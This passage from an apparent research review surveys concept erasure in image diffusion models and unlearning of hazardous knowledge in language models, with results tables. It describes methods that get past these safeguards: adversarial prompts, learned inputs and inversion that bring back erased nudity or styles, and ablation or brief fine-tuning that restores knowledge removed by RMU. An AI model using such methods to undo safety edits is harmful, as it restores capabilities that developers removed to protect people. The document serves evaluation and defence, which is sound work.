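If γ is a straight line, this is always the same vector times α. Otherwise, the direction changes along the curve. On FLUX.1 Schnell with one denoising step, the curve lowered the FID against images made by direct prompting from 47.9 to 28.6. When both methods were fitted to only the first three settings and then used to steer to the last two, the curve again did better (61.7 against 89.1).

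In these results, concepts are only moderately curved. The learned curve for hair, which bends the most, has about 25% of its variation outside the best straight line, and the curve for facial expression has 14%. The curve also leaves 47% of the measured changes in activation unexplained, compared with 62% for the line, so much of what the model does between settings fits neither.

How straight a path looks also depends on the space in which it is measured. *ELROND* (2026) describes 700 transitions made by moving in equal steps between two text inputs. The images changed smoothly, but their paths were strongly curved in CLIP's vector space. This is a reason for some caution about Butt and colleagues' CLIP-based scores, but not about their measurements inside FLUX.

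The two 2026 results can both be true because they come from different tests. Meral and colleagues add vectors at one fixed strength and check whether the model performs like the trained one. Butt and colleagues vary the strength and check whether the model passes through the right states on the way. A vector can lead to the right endpoint without producing the right intermediate states. Similarly, in SHIFT, a linear classifier could detect concepts in FLUX's text stream very reliably, but this doesn't mean that moving along a line changes them evenly.

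Another difference is that Butt and colleagues computed their straight direction from activations, whereas Meral and colleagues optimised their vectors for the output. The first method is much like the averaging that did so badly on text rendering. Fitting a separate vector to the output for "wavy hair" would show how much of the failure comes from using a straight line and how much from the way the direction was chosen.

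In the reinforcement-learning result, two vectors fitted from different starting points gave nearly the same gain, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33, where 1 would mean the same direction. Many different constant shifts seem to be good enough, so the result doesn't show that legible text has a direction of its own. Butt and colleagues call linearity a local approximation, which also fits the early findings in h-space, where a smile is a fairly small change to a face.

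## Tests of whether erased concepts are gone

According to the abstract of the ESD paper, even a user with the weights cannot get around the erasure, but later in 2023 Pham and colleagues recovered concepts from early erasure methods by learning a new input vector for each concept, without changing the weights. Researchers have since found many other ways to bring a concept back. In nearly all of these tests, when a concept returns, it is hard to tell whether the model had kept it or the test added it.

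### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways in which a concept can disappear from a model's pictures. Their group includes Gandikota and Bau, who had worked on both ESD and UCE. Bayes' rule makes the distinction clear. The pictures for a prompt c follow

p(x|c) ∝ p(x) · p(c|x)

and an edit can change either factor. In what Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, it mainly changes the second, so the prompt no longer leads to the concept. The model could still draw the concept if something else led it there. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers p(x) for pictures of the concept. The prompt still points the same way, but the model ends up drawing something nearby.

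Prompting an erased model with the concept's name can't show whether the concept is gone or the model just no longer connects the name to it. The model usually draws a coherent picture of something else, but an unedited model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters.

Lu and colleagues therefore tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several other ways, generating over 100,000 images. The tests covered 13 concepts: ten objects, such as churches and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Four of the methods are UCE, RECE and the two variants of ESD. The fifth, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict noise badly for the concept, like the variant Kumari and colleagues had tried. The sixth, the task-vector method, fine-tunes the model to draw the concept more often, then applies the weight change in reverse, much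 like a slider at a negative setting. The seventh, STEREO, searches for inputs that bring the concept back, erases those too, and repeats.

The table gives percentages from Papernotes' summary of the final version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* A learned input is a text vector optimised to make the erased model draw the concept. An adversarial prompt also comes from an automated search but consists of actual tokens. The last column shows how often a classifier recognised other concepts.

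| Method | Concept returns with learned input | Concept returns with adversarial prompt | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

When the prompt was only the concept's name, the erased concept appeared less than 5% of the time with every method. Learned inputs raised that rate for UCE to almost 78%, the rate for the unedited model. The concept came back most often with UCE, ESD-x and RECE, which edit only cross-attention. It came back about half as often with ESD-u, which edits the other layers, as with ESD-x.

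The methods that best resisted the tests also damaged the model most. Gradient ascent's 0.6% may mean that the concept is gone, or that the model has become worse at drawing in general. Both are probably partly true, since unrelated concepts were recognised only 52.2% of the time.

Learned inputs are also a debatable test of whether a model retains a concept. Textual Inversion, the technique behind them, can teach a model new concepts, so some of a recovered concept may come from the images used to learn the input.

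### Tests that keep the ordinary prompt

Lu and colleagues' other tests don't optimise an input. The table shows how often the concept returned in these tests, in percent. The figures come from Papernotes, which doesn't report them for ESD-u.

| Method | Filling in a masked picture | Finishing a started picture | Classifier guidance | Extra noise | Guidance and noise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
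| UCE | 69.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 21.9 | 75.6 |
| ESD-x | 69.1 | 37.8 | 47.8 | 30.7 | 73.3 |
| RECE | 68.2 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 13.0 | 36.7 |
| Task vector | 66.8 | 2.4 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 63.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The alarming numbers in the first column are weak evidence that the concepts survive erasure. The erased model receives a picture of the concept with the middle masked out and fills the gap. The classifier then judges the whole picture, most of which is untouched, so it can often recognise the object whatever the model draws. Inspecting the filled area is more informative. The task-vector model, which resists learned inputs well, still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

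For the second column, the original model runs the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The early steps already fix much of the layout, which makes the erased concept easier to produce. Every method is tested this way, so the differences in their rates, which range from 1.1% to 42.7%, must come from the erased models. When the original model ran ten steps instead of five, the rate rose to 21.2% for STEREO but only to 3.2% for gradient ascent.

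The noise test adds more randomness than usual at each denoising step, so the sampler explores a wider range of images. If an edit only steers around a concept, some of these images should still show it. In some cases the test brought back a church when learned inputs and adversarial prompts had both failed. Lu and colleagues generated several images and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept, which favours recovery. Much of the effect may not need the extra noise. With an ordinary sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, the concept returned in 13.0% of images for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE.

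In the final version of the paper, Lu and colleagues added classifier guidance, training a small classifier for the concept and using its gradient to steer the erased model. With this guidance and extra noise, models edited with UCE and ESD-x produced the concept about as often as the unedited model.

The classifier has learned the concept from pictures, however, so its gradient might add the concept to the image. If the classifier could produce the concept without the model's help, it should also have succeeded on the model erased with gradient ascent, but the success rate there was only 3.7%. That model is heavily damaged, though, so this check isn't conclusive.

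Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the concept as erasure grew stronger. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images degraded steadily and tended to settle on one substitute, while with ESD they changed abruptly and became varied. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, but a consistent substitute is weak evidence by itself, since UCE is designed to produce one.

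The study concludes that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is strong for UCE and ESD-x, because quite different tests agree. Methods in between are harder to classify. Task vectors, for example, resist learned inputs but not classifier guidance. The study tested only one, old image model and no abstract concepts such as violence.

### Starting from a picture

A sampler that adds no fresh noise always turns a given starting noise into the same picture. Running it backwards from a picture, which is called inversion, gives a starting noise that reproduces the picture. Image-editing software routinely uses inversion.

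*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tests nine erasure methods on six concepts by looking for starting noise that makes the model recreate images of the erased concept. If a model no longer has a concept, no likely starting noise should lead to a good picture of it. The noise must be likely because, with complete freedom to choose it, one might force a model to produce almost anything. The study therefore measures both the quality of the reconstructed picture and the probability of the noise. Across many methods and kinds of concept, it found likely noise that recreated the supposedly erased images, and many different starting points for each image. This suggests that erasing a concept completely may be intractable.

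Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared prompts, learned inputs and inverted pictures on the same models. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased object. "Erased model" means the tester computed the input on the edited weights, and "original model" means the tester had only the public Stable Diffusion. The rows for inverted pictures use a blank prompt.

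| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned input, original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned input, erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted picture, original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted picture, erased model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler's training against adversarial prompts worked against those prompts, helped somewhat against learned inputs, and did not help against images inverted on the erased model.

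In the inversion tests, the erased models produced the object more often with a blank prompt than with a prompt naming it, though the rate was above 50% even with the name. An unedited model would be unlikely to behave this way. The result makes sense if the edits act through the prompt, so that naming the object triggers the avoidance and a blank prompt does not.

An inverted picture carries a lot of information about the original, so a high rate partly shows that inversion works. The obvious control would be a model that never learned the concept.

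Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which finds the parts of the image that attend to the erased concept and replaces them with noise partway through sampling. In the hardest setting, it cut the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 42.2% for Receler and 54.4% for UCE. But the attacker in that setting has the erased model's weights and could run the model without IRECE.

### Training the concept back in

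In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) instead changed the weights, by briefly fine-tuning models from which ESD or UCE had erased one of ten objects or one of five painters' styles. They used either ESD-Attack, which reverses ESD's objective so that training pushes toward the concept, or DreamBooth, which trains on pictures of the concept. The table gives average recognition of the ten objects, in percent. The original model scored 74.9.

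| Erased with | After erasure | After ESD-Attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

In a timing test on one object, both kinds of training took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. ESD's claim of permanence therefore does not seem to hold against anyone who has the weights.

Whether the concepts were "dormant" is less clear. Liu and Zhang say that ESD-Attack uses signals inside the erased model, but their notation doesn't show which model supplies the training target. In a model erased with ESD, the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt points away from the concept, so adding it should erase the concept further. A recovery to 76.7%, slightly above the original, is easier to explain if the target came from the original model, which would mean that the training copied the concept back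 from that model.

DreamBooth has a similar problem because it can teach a model concepts that were never in it. For Caravaggio's style, a CLIP-based similarity score was 0.226 in the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth. A score so far above the original looks more like new learning than recovery of what was erased. DreamBooth's effects were also erratic. Golf balls had largely survived UCE, with 68.5% still recognised, but training on pictures of golf balls lowered this to 15.0%. A test that distinguishes new learning from recovery would have to compare how fast an erased model learns the concept with how fast a model that never had it does.

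Suriyakumar and colleagues reported in 2024 that erased concepts can return after further fine-tuning on harmless material, so an ordinary user may undo an erasure without meaning to. This would be a problem for developers such as Black Forest Labs, who publish models for others to fine-tune.

### Damage to other concepts

Researchers now study interference in its own right. EraseBench, a 2025 benchmark that Weng and colleagues cite, measures how erasing a concept degrades pictures of other concepts. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues report that fine-tuning can make pictures for the erased concept look abnormal and reduce the quality of pictures for unrelated concepts. They attribute both problems to erasing very different concepts in the same way.

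*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* treats concepts as points in a graph and measures how erasing one affects the others. It finds that the damage is limited to nearby concepts, so average scores over everyday captions can miss it. The paper's method, AGE, chooses a separate replacement for each erased concept instead of mapping them all to a neutral word or a blank prompt.

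Later results suggest that AGE's gentleness makes its erasure easier to bypass. When *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AGE to erase nudity, the FID on ordinary pictures was 16.79, almost the same as the original model's 16.70. But an automated prompt attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, succeeded 90.1% of the time, compared with 73.2% against ESD and 79.6% against UCE.

### Training against the attacks

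The main response to these tests is to include the attack in the erasure process, as STEREO does. Against learned inputs, STEREO cut the recovery rate to about a tenth of ESD-x's. How much it harms the model's other images depends heavily on the measure. On everyday captions, Li and colleagues found that STEREO raised the FID only from 16.70 to 18.27. In Lu and colleagues' test, though, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts 52.8% of the time after STEREO, compared with 75.0% after UCE. By that measure, STEREO does about as much damage as gradient ascent.

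Li and colleagues think that adversarial training often fails because the erasure starts from a single word that may lie far from the centre of its concept. In their comparison, erasing "nudity" with ESD greatly changed the model's noise predictions for "nudity" and "naked", but barely changed those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Attackers can use the parts of the concept that remain.

Their method, AEGIS, therefore searches for a text vector c′ near the centre and puts it into ESD's target:

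target = ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c′) − ε(x)]

This change alone lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD from 76.1% to 26.1%. Adding it to AdvUnlearn, which already trains against adversarial prompts, lowered the rate from 64.8% to 5.6%.

To protect other concepts, AEGIS limits how far the weights move from their original values. Suppose training has shifted two weights by (1, 0), and the next erasing step would add (0.5, 0.3). The 0.5 would move the weights further in the direction they have already shifted, so at full strength AEGIS removes it and adds only (0, 0.3). AEGIS doesn't change steps that wouldn't increase the shift. Unlike UCE, it needs no list of concepts to preserve.

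The table shows Li and colleagues' results for nudity. The first three columns give the success rates, in percent, of attacks that search for prompts. SalUn is an erasure method that changes only the weights most relevant to the concept.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 83.1 | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD | 87.9 | 73.2 | 69.7 | 18.18 | 0.302 |
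| STEREO | 45.8 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 18.27 | 0.286 |
| SalUn | 19.9 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| AEGIS | 12.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 17.43 | 0.303 |

AEGIS resisted the attacks better than SalUn without ruining ordinary pictures. By FID and CLIP score, it even did slightly less damage than ESD.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, object that defences of this kind still work on text. They trained a model on pairs of pictures instead, each consisting of a picture x₀ that shows the concept and an edited copy x′ that doesn't. For Van Gogh, the copy is a realistic version of the same scene. Training adds noise to x₀ as usual to get xₜ, then asks for the noise prediction that would make the sampler arrive at x′:

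target = (xₜ − √ᾱₜ · x′)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)

If a number is 1.0 in the picture and 0.2 in its copy, with √ᾱₜ = 0.8, √(1 − ᾱₜ) = 0.6 and added noise of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The target noise is (1.1 − 0.16)/0.6, or about 1.57. Removing this noise gives (1.1 − 0.94)/0.8 = 0.2, the value in the copy.

The model learns this target for both the picture's prompt and a blank one. Another term keeps its predictions on the edited copies close to the original model's.

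Xiang and colleagues tested the result with six attacks that use prompts or learned inputs, and with TINA+, an inversion attack that uses no text. The table gives the percentage success rates of the best text attack and TINA+ for three erased concepts.

| Method | Van Gogh, text | Van Gogh, inversion | Taylor Swift, text | Taylor Swift, inversion | Nudity, text | Nudity, inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
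| None | 96 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 70.5 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 32 | 60 | 98 | 96 | 46.5 | 39.0 |
| STEREO | 4 | 46 | 0 | 94 | 1.1 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.1 | 0 |

STEREO stopped nearly every text attack, but inversion still produced images of Taylor Swift 94% of the time, and nudity slightly more often than in the unedited model. VisualErase's low rates show that inversion does not always produce the erased concept, which helps to answer the doubt about inversion tests.

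Ablations of the method also support Lu and colleagues' distinction. Inversion recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time after training only the predictions for the prompt, but 2% of the time after training only those for a blank prompt, which correspond to p(x). It recovered the style 46% of the time when the full method was restricted to the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which UCE edits.

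VisualErase reduces image quality relatively little, as measured by FID, and trains relatively quickly. For Van Gogh, the FID rose from 14.0 to 14.7, compared with 15.8 for STEREO, and training took 14 minutes instead of 30. For nudity, the FID rose to 15.5, and the model sometimes drew a blur in place of clothing. The method also requires pictures of the concept and suitable edits of them, whereas ESD requires only the concept's name.

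The two 2026 papers report very different results for STEREO. The P4D attack recovered nudity 45.8% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests and never in Xiang and colleagues'. Part of the gap probably comes from how the papers detected nudity. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet, a common detector, often flagged harmless pictures, so they used a stricter model that counts only recognisable, explicit nudity. Under this standard, P4D succeeded only 40.7% of the time even on the unedited diffusion model, compared with 100% in Li and colleagues' tests. Success rates from different papers therefore aren't comparable, even when the attack has the same name.

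Both papers also measure side effects mainly by FID and CLIP score on everyday captions, measures that made STEREO look fairly harmless. AEGIS and VisualErase might do worse on Lu and colleagues' check of unrelated objects. AEGIS's main comparison includes only prompt attacks, so its resistance to inverted pictures is unclear. VisualErase's tests include inversion, but none of its seven attacks changes the model's weights. Liu and Zhang tested fine-tuning only on ESD and UCE, but a few minutes of training on pictures of Van Gogh's paintings might also restore his style in a model erased with VisualErase.

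## Erasing knowledge from language models

When developers want to remove something from a language model, it is usually knowledge, such as facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. Researchers call this "unlearning", and most measure it with the questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote the original version's 4,157 four-choice questions, which cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry and come close to dangerous knowledge without containing it.

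Random guessing scores 25%, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A score somewhat above 25% therefore doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge.

### Erasure of Language Memory

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, carry the idea behind ESD over to text. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the language model itself as the classifier, as classifier-free guidance does. A text probably belongs to a topic if it becomes more probable when a sentence such as "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" stands in front of it. ELM uses two such sentences, c₋ for the specialist and c₊ for a novice who knows nothing about the topic. For each candidate next token v, it sets the target probability

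P*(v) ∝ P(v) · [P(v|c₊) / P(v|c₋)]^η

where every probability also depends on the text so far, and η sets the strength. In terms of logits, the target is

z(x) + η · [z(x, c₊) − z(x, c₋)]

This is the Concept Sliders target with logits in place of noise predictions. ESD's target contrasts the concept with a blank prompt instead of an opposite concept.

Suppose a technical term and a vague word each have a probability of 10%. A novice would write the term 2% of the time and the vague word 20% of the time. A specialist would write the term 20% of the time and the vague word 10% of the time. At η = 1, the term's weight falls to 1% and the vague word's rises to 20% before rescaling.

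Gandikota and colleagues use η = 500. At that strength, if the novice gives a token a probability only 1% lower than the specialist does, the formula multiplies that token's probability by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Taken literally, the formula puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest ratio of novice to specialist probability, whether or not it fits the sentence. This may be why smaller models needed extra training to write fluently.

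The frozen original model supplies all the targets, as in ESD. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The erasing loss compares the edited model's predictions with P* on passages about the unwanted topic. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages for biology and 1,000 for cybersecurity, each at most 700 characters long.
- The retaining loss compares its predictions with the original model's on other text.
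- The fluency loss uses continuations that the frozen model writes by sampling from P*, after a stock remark that proposes a change of subject. The edited model learns to write the same continuations.

On Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, leaving out the retaining loss reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 58.5% to 23.6%. Leaving out the fluency loss made the model produce gibberish on the erased topics, although two much larger models did not need the fluency loss.

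ELM trains only a rank-4 LoRA, in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, because earlier work such as ROME had located factual knowledge in the early and middle layers. Training the layers without the low-rank limit erased slightly more, with 25.4% accuracy on the biology questions compared with 29.7% for the LoRA, but MMLU accuracy fell to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% for the LoRA.

The table compares ELM with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues released with WMDP. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the edited model's text about the erased topics. Lower perplexity indicates more fluent text.

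| Model | Method | Biology, % | Cybersecurity, % | MMLU, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
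| Llama 3 70B | None | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU erase knowledge about equally well, but ELM leaves the model more fluent. On Llama 3, RMU leaves the model more fluent, perhaps because it erases much less. Gandikota and colleagues had to choose RMU's settings for Llama 3, so RMU might have performed better with different ones.

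Low perplexity doesn't mean that an answer makes sense. ELM's reply to one virology question was a list of famous quotations with doubtful attributions.

ELM also reduced Llama 2's accuracy on questions about Harry Potter from 66.4% to 38.3%, while an earlier method designed for that purpose lowered it only to 58.6%. An automated search for adversarial prompts failed to recover erased content from ELM models after more than 5,000 steps, though it succeeded against the original models within 200.

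### A random vector trained into the weights

RMU changes activations instead of output probabilities. It draws a random vector u of length 1 before training and keeps it fixed. With h(x) for the activations at one chosen layer and h₀(x) for those of the original model, training minimises

‖h(x) − c·u‖² on text about the unwanted topic, plus α‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on other text

The number c makes the target large, and α weights the second term, which keeps the model's other behaviour unchanged.

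RMU is closely related to steering vectors. The original version of *The WMDP Benchmark* used a method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), with the target

h₀(x) + c · [h₀("You are a novice at …") − h₀("You are an expert at …")]

This is practically Activation Addition, except that the weights are trained to reproduce the shift on hazardous text. CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions to 29.3%, about the same as RMU's 30.5%. The direction of the shift therefore seems to matter little for forgetting, but it can affect the model's other behavior. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), replacing RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness made models more truthful while they still unlearned the hazardous material.

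A steering vector added at run time doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without it. RMU builds the steering into the weights, so it can't be left out in the same way, and it takes effect only on the unwanted topic. But the model may still contain the knowledge.

An informal research note from 2024, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, tested this on Zephyr-7B. It averaged the difference between the RMU model's activations and the original's on hazardous prompts, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, then removed the components along these two directions from the RMU model's activations as it ran. The model mostly stopped producing gibberish and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity ones. This is a diagnosis more than a practical attack, since anyone with the original model has no need to repair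 the edited one. The results suggest that RMU makes knowledge harder to reach partly by covering it with noise and partly in some other way.

Further training can also remove the noise. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning an RMU model on just 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. Because the examples didn't contain the hazardous knowledge, the model must have kept it.

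Li and colleagues mainly wanted to protect models whose weights stay private. A company would apply unlearning just before serving a model, and attackers could only send prompts. RMU may still be useful in that setting, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning on the erased material itself is harder to interpret, because it may simply teach the facts again. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test that largely avoids this problem:

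1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them into five parts.
2. Apply unlearning to all five parts.
3. Retrain the model on four of them, 628 questions in all.
4. Test it on the 157 questions in the fifth.

If the model recovers the facts in the fifth part, they must have been in its weights, since the retraining didn't include them. As a check, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on birthdays of invented people, which it had never seen. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out birthdays right, not far above chance.

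The tests covered three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from historical dates, MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model after the same retraining. This overstates the recovery somewhat because guessing also earns points, but most of the knowledge had still survived. For example, a model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, which would count as 42% recovery if the original scored 60%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original.

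Stronger unlearning didn't remove the facts. Retraining still recovered most of the historical dates when RMU was set so high that the model became nearly useless, with accuracy on unrelated material down to 25%.

The exception was knowledge added by fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays and then tried to erase them, the recovery rate stayed below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, though it was high for RMU. Benchmarks that teach a model made-up facts and then erase them may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because a method might leave each one hidden in a different place, so that recovering some wouldn't recover the rest.

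Deeb and Roger didn't test ELM. Gandikota and colleagues retrained their own Zephyr-7B model on the texts used for erasure, and its score on the biology questions rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering 36% of the lost accuracy. On cybersecurity the score rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%. ELM looks much more robust than RMU, but the tests differ. Gandikota and colleagues retrained on plain text, whereas Deeb and Roger used questions in the same format as the evaluation and kept the best of six learning rates. The texts used for erasure may also contain some of the answers, so part of the recovery could be new learning.

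Newer methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain why the older ones fail. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations, and unlearning mainly changes the activations along these. Retraining then reverses those changes fastest. In a simplified analysis, the share of the change that T steps of retraining undo along one direction is about

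1 − exp(−k · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and k is a constant. If k · T = 3, retraining undoes 95% of the change where σ² = 1, but only 3% where σ² = 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which leaves only minor directions to change. They call this Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). MCU works best when combined with CIR, a 2025 method that removes dominant directions from the training gradients, and with an objective that makes some of the network's internal outputs perpendicular to their original values. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, in percent, on held-out facts before and after retraining.

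| Method | Cybersecurity, before | after | Biology, before | after | Dates, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – | 68.4 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| CIR with MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Retraining on questions might teach a model tricks such as choosing the longest answer. RMU also fails on the dates, where that trick can't work because years are all the same length.

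Most of the improvement comes from CIR, with a smaller gain from MCU. The combination also reduces general performance much less than RMU does. In the biology test, MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.5% with the combination and to 45.5% with RMU. However, according to Xiao and colleagues' own formula, longer retraining should undo more of the change, so near-chance scores here don't show that the knowledge is gone.

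Results from two other papers are mixed. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrains models on a tenth of the erased material and compares them with a model that never saw any of it, which is the right control. Its best variant stays close to that model throughout. *BLADE* (2026) proposes another low-rank method and reports that erasure weakens for both this method and its strongest competitor when the models are retrained on the erased material, although this retraining could also be teaching the facts again.

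### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start, much as Stability AI tried to do with explicit images for Stable Diffusion 2.0. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. They searched every document for words from a list of specialist terms. The stricter version of the filter removed any document with at least two of these words, about 8 to 9% of all documents. In the milder version, a small classifier checked documents again during the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training.

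The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They performed at chance on a version of the biology questions that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the filtered topics, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models protected by circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes activations on harmful text to be perpendicular to their original values. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

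Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when a model was fine-tuned and then given the passage with the questions. They also added false documents about the topic to the training data, which did no better than filtering alone.

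*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further and trains against the filtered documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Gradient ascent badly damages finished language and image models, but here the ordinary training seems to repair most of the damage along the way. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of dropping whole documents.

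| Method | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage grows with model size. At the larger size, it harmed performance on biology questions slightly more than filtering alone.

Filtering failed here after 100,000 tokens, whereas the models in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* still resisted after 300 million. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Glarou and Jaggi measure how well a model predicts medical text in general, which can improve quickly as the model picks up common terms and the usual style of a paper. O'Brien and colleagues test for specific facts. Their models were also much larger and their topic much narrower.

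### Robustness in text and in images

Concepts and knowledge erased from an already trained model tend to come back, in both image and language models. A more precise comparison is difficult because the two fields measure recovery differently. In image tests, a detector or classifier checks whether generated pictures contain the concept, and a model without the concept should score near zero. Most text tests are multiple choice with four options, so a model without the knowledge still scores about 25% by chance. A score of 50% after recovery therefore means something different in each field, and there is no common scale for ranking ESD against RMU or ELM.

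The two fields also interpret a model's success differently when the input helps it. Many researchers take a successful inversion as evidence that an image model still has the concept. The nearest equivalent for a language model is giving it a passage that contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues treat success on that test as a weakness separate from retained knowledge, because their filtered models had little of the knowledge to begin with.

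Recovery is easier to tell from new learning with facts than with visual concepts, because knowing one date doesn't help a model with another, whereas every picture of a church helps it learn what churches look like. An image version of Deeb and Roger's test might erase 100 unrelated artists, retrain on 80 of them and check whether the other 20 return.

Such a test would be especially useful for gradient ascent, which seemed to destroy concepts in image models in tests that left the weights unchanged. In language models, retraining often recovered facts even when gradient ascent had been used with nothing to protect the rest of the model. The result in image models may therefore be due more to damage to the model than to removal of the concept.

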